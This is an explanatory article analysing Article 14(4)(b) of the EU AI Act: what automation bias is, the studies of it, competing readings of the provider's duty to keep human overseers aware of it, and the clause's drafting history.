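# The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias: Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act

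## What is automation bias, and what is human oversight under the AI Act?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output automatically, or more than the quality of that output warrants. For example, a nurse shows automation bias by giving the dose a computer proposes even though the bedside chart rules it out. Psychologists first described the tendency in aircraft cockpits and later found it in hospitals, and European Union law now refers to it too.

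The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places its strictest other requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems. Article 14(4)(b) obliges the company that supplies a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias.

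### Omission and commission errors

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots in airline-style "glass cockpits" full of computer displays. They defined automation bias by the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who takes this mental shortcut relies on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have fitted their decision, so an operator's own account of why he followed the machine is weak evidence.

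Automation bias can lead to two types of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students who never had it missed 0.18.

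In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong instructions, and 23.1% of students followed all six. Skitka had told them beforehand that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was about 82%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

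The aid still did more good than harm in this experiment. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) describe a similar pattern in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare. They write that most research on software that supports clinical decisions shows better performance overall, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors the software can introduce.

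The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows those new errors. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

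Those are commission errors, because the evidence against the suggestion was on the reader's screen. The size of the drop would probably be different in a clinic, where a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unlikely to stay in use for long. Some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may also exist because the right ones helped readers. Even so, the results show that experience reduces the influence of a wrong suggestion but does not remove it.

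Chatbots can have the same effect. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked on six fictitious cases with optional help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones. For one group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

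### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) noted that researchers had typically studied complacency separately from automation bias, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

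Complacency and automation bias overlap most clearly in omission errors, because an operator who no longer watches the gauges will miss whatever the aid misses. Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. A person may act on the system's message without looking for anything else, or may notice contrary evidence and discount it. Only the first resembles complacency. This difference matters in practice because an interface that shows more evidence will do little for someone who already sees the evidence and follows the system anyway.

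Algorithm aversion is distrust of a system after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments on it. In one, 361 participants played the role of admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business-school students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results, while others did not. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

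Across the five experiments, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

The same person could plausibly show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, following a tool by habit until it makes a memorable mistake and then ignoring it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) is a legal analysis of the clause. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the two tendencies cancel each other out but leave the question open. They also warn that measures against automation bias could lead people to discount a system's output too much.

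### Counting the errors: an invented example

That risk can be measured by how often overseers accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct ones (under-reliance). In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and a human overseer accepts or rejects each one.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
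| Recommendation is right | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Total | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |

The overseer catches 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and accepts the other 30, so the over-reliance rate is 60%. The overseer also rejects 19 of the 950 right ones, so the under-reliance rate is 2%. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision, 30 + 19 = 49 errors remain, compared with 50 without an overseer.

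Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so a small rise in the rate of under-reliance can cancel a large fall in the rate of over-reliance. If a warning about automation bias leads the overseer to catch 30 of the wrong recommendations instead of 20, over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%. But if the same warning also raises wrongful rejections from 19 to 29, the total number of errors stays at 49, even though under-reliance rises only from 2% to about 3%.

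The example treats all errors as equally bad, a simplification that matters for any real tool. A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital might accept several more needless scans to find one more tumour. The 60% over-reliance rate also doesn't prove automation bias by itself. Some of the 30 cases may be so hard that the overseer would have got them wrong without any tool. Checking this requires a comparison with people who decide unaided, like the one in Skitka's experiment.

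### Providers, deployers and overseers

Three parties matter for Article 14. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the company or body that uses the system under its authority, such as an employer, a bank or a hospital. An overseer is a natural person whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system.

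If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the chain's recruiter who reviews each ranking is the overseer. The firm may be based outside Europe, because under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers who place systems on the Union market wherever they are established.

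The provider in this example may never meet the recruiter. It controls the screen the recruiter looks at and the tool's instructions, but the chain decides how many rankings the recruiter must review in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 puts the duty about automation bias on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer. Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the support they need.

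### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The wording in force is on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Article 14 has five paragraphs.

Under the basic requirement in Article 14(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including the human-machine interface, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether a system is used as the provider intends or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so it is partly a backstop.

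Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures that the deployer can carry out, or do both. For the applicant-ranking tool, the provider could build in a screen that makes the recruiter open an application before accepting its rank. It could also recommend that the supermarket chain limit the number of rankings per hour.

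Paragraph 4 turns to the overseers themselves. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, in particular where the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people take;
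- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Points (a), (c), (d) and (e) concern the system's limits, output and controls, while point (b) concerns the overseer's habits of mind. It describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The power to override an output under point (d) depends largely on awareness of this bias, since an overseer who accepts outputs by habit will seldom use it. It is open to dispute how much point (b) requires of a provider, which could be anything from a printed notice to a measurable drop in over-reliance.

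Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 does not require a second person to check the output of any other high-risk system.

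### When the duty starts to apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Under Article 113 of the original EU AI Act, the rules on high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed both dates with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

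The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, a delay of 16 months. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. For AI in regulated products, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the legislators delayed the duty because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be established.

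Many systems will be exempt from the duty for longer than that. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus recitals extend this grace period to further units of the same type and model. If the software firm sells its first copy of the applicant-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers without meeting Article 14. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

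## What does Article 14(4)(b) require: a notice, awareness, or less over-reliance?

Article 14(4)(b) has three possible readings. Under the notice reading, a provider complies by telling overseers that automation bias exists. Under the awareness reading, it must supply a system that actually keeps overseers aware of the bias while they work. Under the outcome reading, that awareness must also lead overseers to accept fewer wrong outputs. A provider could satisfy the notice reading with one printed sentence, but the outcome reading could force it to redesign its product and test it on people. The duty does not yet apply, so courts have not enforced it, and the arguments rest on the wording and the rules around it.

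### The clause, phrase by phrase

The phrase "provided to the deployer in such a way" in paragraph 4 covers everything the provider hands over, including the software, its screens and its manual. It does not mention information, which the Act regulates separately. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the provider's oversight measures (Official Journal of the European Union, French edition, 2024). If a sentence in the manual were the only measure against automation bias, the manual would have no separate measure to describe. The phrase also ties the duty to the moment of supply, so the duty does not cover what the deployer later does in its own workplace.

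Overseers must be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias, which means they must be able to remain aware of it. A provider that fits a working stop button has enabled the overseer to halt the system under point (e), even if the overseer never presses it. Similarly, a provider could comply with point (b) even if a few overseers forget about automation bias. But while an overseer can decide to press the button, one who has forgotten about the bias cannot decide to become aware of it again, because they do not know there is anything to remember. Enabling someone to remain aware therefore seems to require something that reminds them of the bias.

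Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" to mean that a provider need not fully implement every point of paragraph 4 in every high-risk system. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" or "proportionate". Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, still expect demanding standards in general, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

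The words "remain aware" are the best textual support for requiring more than a one-time notice. An overseer who read a warning on the first day and forgot it by the third month has not remained aware. But the clause leaves open what counts as awareness. It could mean that overseers can explain the bias when asked, or that they have it in mind each time they look at an output, which is far harder to achieve.

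Overseers have to be aware only of a "possible tendency", and nothing in these words requires them to notice when they are over-relying in a particular case. The clause also doesn't specify whose tendency it means. Laux and Ruschemeier take it to be the overseers' own susceptibility, but an overseer who knows that people in general rely too much on machines would arguably satisfy the words. The consolidated text published by the European Commission gives some support to this general meaning, because point (b) refers to the output of "a high-risk AI system", while the other four points refer to "the high-risk AI system". On that reading, point (b) would not oblige a provider to tell overseers where its own tool tends to go wrong. Point (a) largely covers this, since it requires that overseers understand the tool's limitations.

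Article 14(4)(b) covers "automatically relying" on an output as well as "over-relying" on it. Someone relies automatically when they accept an output without thinking about it, even if the output is right. A recruiter who accepts 100 correct rankings without opening any of the applications has relied automatically 100 times but accepted no wrong output. This is a problem for the outcome reading, which measures success by counting accepted errors and would therefore miss a habit that the clause covers.

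The duty applies "in particular" to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, but not only to them. A system that adjusts the pressure in a gas network by itself while an operator watches could also fall under point (b). Because the legislators singled out tools that recommend decisions, the provider of such a tool will find it hard to argue that proportionality excuses it from the duty.

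### The French and Spanish texts, and recital 73

All official language versions of an EU regulation have equal authority, so an argument from one English word is weak if the other versions lack it. The French and Spanish versions have no equivalent of "remain". In the French version, overseers must have the possibility "d'avoir conscience" of the tendency, and the Spanish edition of the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) has "ser conscientes". Both phrases mean "to be aware".

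This weakens the case against a one-time notice but does not defeat it. Being aware is still a state of mind of the overseer, and neither version uses the ordinary word for being informed. Where language versions differ, the EU's Court of Justice looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules. Article 14(1) is relevant because in all three languages it requires that people can oversee the system throughout the period of use.

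The three versions also agree that this oversight must be effective. The English text has "effectively overseen", the French "un contrôle effectif" and the Spanish "vigilados de manera efectiva". The French adjective is slightly ambiguous, because it often means real rather than nominal, and French has "efficace" for something that achieves its aim. But EU law also uses "effectif" where the English has "effective", as in the right to an effective remedy, so the difference is probably too small to base an argument on.

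Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, covers human oversight. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that this recital does not explain the risk of automation bias. Griesel and Matschak describe an earlier version, then numbered 48, under which oversight measures should ensure, where appropriate, that a system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator. The adopted recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. A mechanism inside the system is more than a sentence in a manual, so the recital gives some support to those who want more than a notice. However, it concerns decisions to intervene and has its own "as appropriate" qualifier.

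### The case for each reading

The notice reading draws on the clause's modest wording: "enabled", "possible", and "a" system instead of "the" system. It is also the cheapest to comply with, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt it.

The main objection to reading Article 14(4)(b) as requiring only a notice comes from Article 9, on risk management. Article 9(5) requires a provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of what Articles 9 to 15 imply, lists automation bias as a risk source, separate from unsuitable interfaces and overseers' poor understanding of the system. The list is not official, but if Article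 9 does cover automation bias, a provider must consider what design could do before relying on a warning.

The awareness reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of the words. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 14 similarly describes people who monitor and override the system "with awareness of potential over-reliance on AI outputs". In *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, an early analysis of the Commission's 2021 proposal, Pfister (2022) called the clause an "obligation to be aware" and considered this seemingly small requirement difficult to comply with. That label is slightly misleading, because Article 14 imposes no duty on the overseers. The duty falls on the provider and concerns what its product enables overseers to do.

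Laux and Ruschemeier defend a version of the outcome reading, arguing that Article 14 requires effective measures that reduce the likelihood of automation bias. This is weaker than a guarantee that over-reliance will fall in every workplace, since a measure can make errors less likely without preventing them all. They do not think the wording requires a provider to predict how overseers will overcorrect or undercorrect its system and adjust the outputs to minimise the expected harm from errors.

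If Article 14(4)(b) is read to require less over-reliance, that reading must also count correct outputs that overseers wrongly reject. Otherwise, a provider could reduce over-reliance by making its tool look untrustworthy. Laux and Ruschemeier think the present clause gives providers an incentive to do something similar, for example by notifying overseers of doubts about the output. When staff then reject correct recommendations, this would harm the deployer and might also harm the people affected by the decisions.

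### Laux and Ruschemeier's argument from effectiveness

Their case for going beyond notice has five steps:

1. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system.
2. Effectiveness is therefore the legal standard for the measures that Article 14 demands, including those under point (b).
3. A measure that is meant to make overseers aware meets this standard only if it does make them aware, so someone has to assess whether it worked.
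4. The ultimate aim of making overseers aware of the bias is to reduce how often it occurs.
5. If awareness alone does not achieve this, the provider must take further measures, as far as they are proportionate and supported by research.

The opening words of paragraph 4 support the second step, because the five points exist "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". A provider could reply that the list defines effective oversight completely, so a system that satisfies points (a) to (e) need not pass any further test. But Sterz and colleagues treat the five points as indicators, and Article 14(1) as a minimum level of effectiveness that the measures must reach. They expect courts to examine the measures against that requirement.

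A comparison with data-protection law supports the same conclusion. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which can naturally be read as requiring a human in the decision process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on types of human involvement in AI, points out that someone who merely rubber-stamps outputs could formally fill that role, and argues that Article 14's standard of effective oversight requires more than presence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

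The third step leads to the awareness reading. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that requiring effective oversight would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. Article 9 strengthens their argument. Article 9(6) requires providers to test that their systems comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, and Article 9(8) requires them to use metrics and thresholds defined in advance. A provider that has never tested its oversight measures on people will struggle to show that it met these testing requirements for Article 14.

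The fourth step is the most open to doubt. It plausibly describes the rule's purpose, because a rejected job applicant gains nothing from the recruiter's awareness unless it changes how the recruiter decides. In criminal-law scholarship, *El sesgo de automatización en la supervisión humana* (Trincado Castán, 2025) also counts the bias among the main obstacles to effective oversight. But a rule's purpose can be wider than what the rule requires. Speed limits exist to reduce deaths, but a driver who obeys the limit and still kills someone has not broken it. The legislators may likewise have chosen to require awareness, knowing that it would not always work.

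Laux and Ruschemeier partly accept this. They call the formulation weak, suggest that it may reflect how little researchers know about remedies, and ask whether the Act should have regulated the bias directly. Their outcome reading is therefore a proposal for interpreting the clause. It depends on the fifth step, which needs evidence that awareness is insufficient. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions after a warning that the aid could be wrong, which is one reason to suspect that awareness is not enough.

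Applying Article 14(1) leads to nearly the same result as reading "aware" in point (b) to mean "less over-reliant", and it fits the text better. If overseers can explain automation bias perfectly but still accept almost every wrong output, they are not effectively overseeing the system, and a court could find a breach of Article 14(1). It would make little difference to the provider which provision was breached, because Article 16(a) obliges it to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

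### What makes oversight effective?

The argument depends heavily on the word "effective", which the Act does not define. Sterz and colleagues propose a definition that starts from the aim of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has four things:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone whose stop button is broken lacks this power.
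- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make the overseer morally responsible for reducing the risk. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given context. A court that adopted their definition would still have to set a threshold.

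Automation bias can damage every condition except causal power. It reduces epistemic access because the overseer stops gathering information. This effect is strongest when the system is usually right, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. After a long period without bad consequences, the overseer may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a failure of self-control or a drift in intentions. Months of seeing the tool get things right can therefore weaken the effect of a warning in a manual.

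Their example of self-control also suggests a fair reading of "enabled". They consider human oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. The same test could apply to point (b). A provider would breach it if ordinary overseers could not be expected to stay aware of the bias under the conditions for which it sells the system, but not merely because one careless overseer forgot.

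Awareness of one bias can also do little to meet the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues find point (b) out of place among the more technical provisions around it, since exhaustion and other biases can also impair oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their framework and on workshops, adds that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A well-designed, satisfying task could still make suitable intentions more likely.

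### Objections from the wording, the workplace and proportionality

If the legislators had wanted to require less over-reliance, they could have said so. They did require a result in paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, where the measures must "ensure" that each match is double-checked. Paragraph 4 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias. Griesel and Matschak report that the Parliament also proposed obliging providers to ensure that overseers were specifically made aware of automation or confirmation bias. The negotiators left this out of the list of provider obligations and put a modified version into the general duty of AI literacy, which covers a provider's own staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf.

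That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the negotiators kept point (b) and may have thought the extra duty repeated it. But the contrast between "ensure" and "enabled" is hard to dismiss. It rules out any version of the outcome reading that treats every case of over-reliance as a breach. Point (b) could still require that the provider's measures be capable of working, because a measure that has no effect on overseers does not enable them to do anything.

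The provider also doesn't control the workplace, where fatigue, workload and time pressure can cause the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier accept this and suggest that point (b) concerns the factors that the provider does control. Article 9(3) similarly limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But under Article 9(5), the provider must consider the knowledge and training that it can expect of the deployer, and the foreseeable context of use. For example, a provider that advertises that one recruiter can process 300 applications an hour with its ranking tool can hardly blame the deployer when recruiters rush. The sensible test is therefore how ordinary overseers behave under foreseeable conditions, rather than in one badly run office.

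The remaining objection is that proportionality limits how much effort the law can demand. A provider of a low-volume tool might fairly refuse to run an expensive study for a tiny reduction in errors. Laux and Ruschemeier accept this limit and call only for proportionate measures. However, Griesel and Matschak show that the Parliament wanted a proportionality test in paragraph 1, and that the negotiators moved much of it to later paragraphs. As a result, the final text applies proportionality to the measures for achieving effective oversight, but not to the requirement that a system be "effectively overseen". This suggests that a provider may choose a cheaper measure over a costlier one but may not use proportionality to justify a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

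Some doubt that any provider could satisfy an outcome standard, but a provider may be able to make errors from automation bias rarer even if it cannot prevent them entirely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties in oversight contracts, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper concludes that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates this kind of failure but "cannot prevent" it. The figure does not establish that, because it is a share of errors and does not show how often the clinicians were wrong. Article 8(1) already allows for the limits of current knowledge, since providers must meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

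### A CV-ranking tool with one warning sentence

Suppose that the software firm sells the supermarket chain its applicant-ranking tool with a 60-page manual. One sentence on page 41 warns that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. The screen shows a ranked list of applicants and nothing about bias. The design is realistic. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe tools that extract information from CVs and job descriptions, convert it into numbers, score how well each applicant matches the job, and produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

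Even if the clause requires only a notice, it is doubtful that the firm complies. The clause concerns the people who oversee the system, but the firm sends the manual to the chain. If the chain's human resources department files it away, the recruiters never receive the notice. The firm could easily fix this by showing the notice when a recruiter first logs in, or by instructing the chain to pass it on.

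The awareness reading would require more than that login message. Recruiters who saw one general sentence in January may not have it in mind in June, when they are reading their thousandth application. The sentence also mentions only recommendations, so it does little to warn recruiters about the omission errors that a ranked list can cause. If the tool wrongly ranks a strong applicant 180th, the recruiter may never open the application. If the firm added a short explanation of both types of error and repeated it at intervals, and six months later 45 of 50 recruiters could describe the bias and say how it might affect their own work, that would be good evidence of compliance on this reading. It would not prove that they think of the bias when they make decisions.

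The same 50 recruiters could still fail the outcome reading. Suppose the firm gives them 20 applications that the tool has clearly misranked, and they follow the ranking in 12 on average. A comparable group that got no warning also follows it in 12. The explanation has then raised awareness without reducing over-reliance. On Laux and Ruschemeier's argument, the firm would have to look for a proportionate measure that does reduce it, such as a change to the screen.

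The firm may not be responsible for fixing some of the remaining errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict when one person must both guard against unfair outputs and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, doing one task makes it harder for the recruiter to do the other. The chain created that conflict when it assigned the work, so the firm should not be responsible for it under any of the three readings.

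The firm may also have built its tool around another company's general-purpose model, which is the case Punzi and colleagues focus on. The firm often cannot inspect how such a model works, so it may be unable to explain why its tool misranks certain applicants. That makes a specific warning harder to write. The firm can still show recruiters known misrankings and count how many they catch, because this requires access only to the tool's outputs.

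## Why does the Act name automation bias and no other bias?

The published drafting history does not explain why Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias and no other bias. The clause was already in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021, and Parliament proposed no change to it. The fullest explanation is an inference by Laux and Ruschemeier, who suggest that the legislators would rather accept some human mistakes than let machines take over decisions. Several documents from before and after the draft fit that explanation, but none confirms it.

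### Over-reliance in the expert group's questions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the Commission set up in June 2018, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines included a trial list of questions for organisations to ask about their own AI systems. One question was whether the organisation had put safeguards in place against overconfidence in, or over-reliance on, a system used in work processes.

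After companies and others tried the list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020) published a final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Two of its questions are whether the system could affect human autonomy by leading end-users to over-rely on it, and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this.

Both questions appear under "Human Agency and Autonomy", near questions about addiction, manipulation and emotional attachment to AI. The list has a separate heading for human oversight, with questions about training for overseers and a stop button. The expert group therefore treated over-reliance mainly as a threat to people's freedom to decide for themselves, while the Act treats it as part of oversight.

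The list may have influenced the clause, since the Commission had already adopted the group's guidelines in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. But the White Paper itself is an unlikely source. Griesel and Matschak list the oversight measures it suggested: human review before or after an output takes effect, live monitoring with the power to intervene, and limits built into the system. These measures give a person control over the system, but none deals with the risk that the person will simply agree with it.

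By April 2021 the Commission was writing about overseers instead of end-users, and had replaced "over-reliance" with the psychologists' term "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain these changes. The proposal mentions bias elsewhere, including in recitals 40 and 44 and where it notes that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, called in October 2020 for more effort against the risk of bias. But according to Laux and Ruschemeier, these passages are general and give no specific instance of automation bias.

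### How the opening words of paragraph 4 changed

In its amendments of 14 June 2023, Parliament proposed changes to points (a) and (e) of Article 14(4) but kept the Commission's wording of point (b) (European Parliament, 2024). It also rewrote the opening words that govern all five points, and the negotiators adjusted those words again for the final text.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
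|---|---|---|---|
| What must enable the overseer | "the measures referred to in paragraph 3" | the system, "provided to the user in such a way" | the system, "provided to the deployer in such a way" |
| Who oversees | "individuals" | "natural persons" | "natural persons" |
| Qualifier | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

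The change in the first row made the duty more clearly the provider's. Under the Commission's draft, the "measures" included steps that the provider only identified and left the user (now called the deployer) to carry out. A provider could have argued that a training course run by the user satisfied point (b). The final wording rules out that argument because it concerns how the provider supplies the system itself.

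"Natural persons" replaced "individuals" to make clear that only human beings can oversee a high-risk system. Griesel and Matschak explain that the German draft had "Personen", which can include companies, and that the draft also assigned some oversight measures to the user, who could be a company.

The word "proportionate", which gave providers an argument for choosing cheaper measures, probably came from the Council. France and the Czech Republic chaired the Council in turn during 2022, and each circulated two drafts that dealt with human oversight. Griesel and Matschak report that the position the Council agreed that December already contained "appropriate and proportionate", and that Parliament took up most of the changes from the French and Czech drafts. The later removal of "to the circumstances" probably makes little difference, because paragraph 3 already ties oversight measures to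 the context of use.

The Commission's original draft already contained the verb "enable", so industry and governments did not win it as a concession during the negotiations. It is still one of the main arguments for a modest reading of the clause.

Parliament proposed an extra duty for providers that named both automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The negotiators dropped that duty, and the final Act does not mention confirmation bias.

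It doesn't follow that they considered confirmation bias unimportant. Griesel and Matschak approve of the AI literacy duty that replaced the proposal because it makes a provider responsible only for people within its own sphere, who may depend on its instructions. That is a reason to limit whom the provider must educate, and it has no bearing on which biases matter.

### The Parliament text that cites experiments

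Laux and Ruschemeier find one detailed passage on automation bias, in what they call "the Parliament's opinion". It is paragraph 57 of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, which a special committee tabled on 5 April 2022. Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

This resolution cannot be the source of the clause, because it came about a year later. The committee listed the Commission's proposal of April 2021 among the documents it had considered. The resolution was also a non-binding statement on general AI policy, separate from Parliament's work on the Act.

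The resolution does show how Parliament thought about the problem while the Act was under negotiation. Paragraph 57 is in the part on foreign policy and security, after paragraphs on hybrid warfare and attacks on infrastructure. In it, Parliament warns that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. It says experiments have shown that this can raise an AI system's autonomy "beyond the supporting role for which it was originally designed", but it does not name the experiments or give a reference for them.

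Parliament also wanted more than awareness. The paragraph calls for safety by design, and for meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training, "in order to overcome such automation bias". This could be cited as background for arguing that Article 14(4)(b) requires over-reliance to be reduced, but it would be weak support because Parliament did not change the wording of point (b) a year later.

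### Does the clause protect human autonomy?

Laux and Ruschemeier present their explanation as an after-the-fact account of the choice. An overseer who over-relies on a system has in effect let the machine decide, whereas wrongly rejecting an output is still a human decision, though a bad one. A legislator who cares most about having people make the decisions might therefore warn overseers only about over-reliance and tolerate wrongful rejections, even though over-correction has its own drawbacks.

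The phrase "automatically relying" fits well with the explanation that the legislators cared about who decides. It covers even the thoughtless approval of correct outputs, and an overseer with this habit has stopped deciding. If the legislators had cared only about wrong decisions, they would have had less reason to mention the habit. But the phrase does not settle the question, because they may also have thought that a harmless habit would lead to errors later.

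The history of the stop button in point (e) also supports the autonomy explanation. Parliament wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, but the negotiators left it out. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand, because switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. They also question whether people are better than AI at decisions that demand great precision or speed. The final text requires the system to stop in a safe state but contains no general exception for interventions that make things worse.

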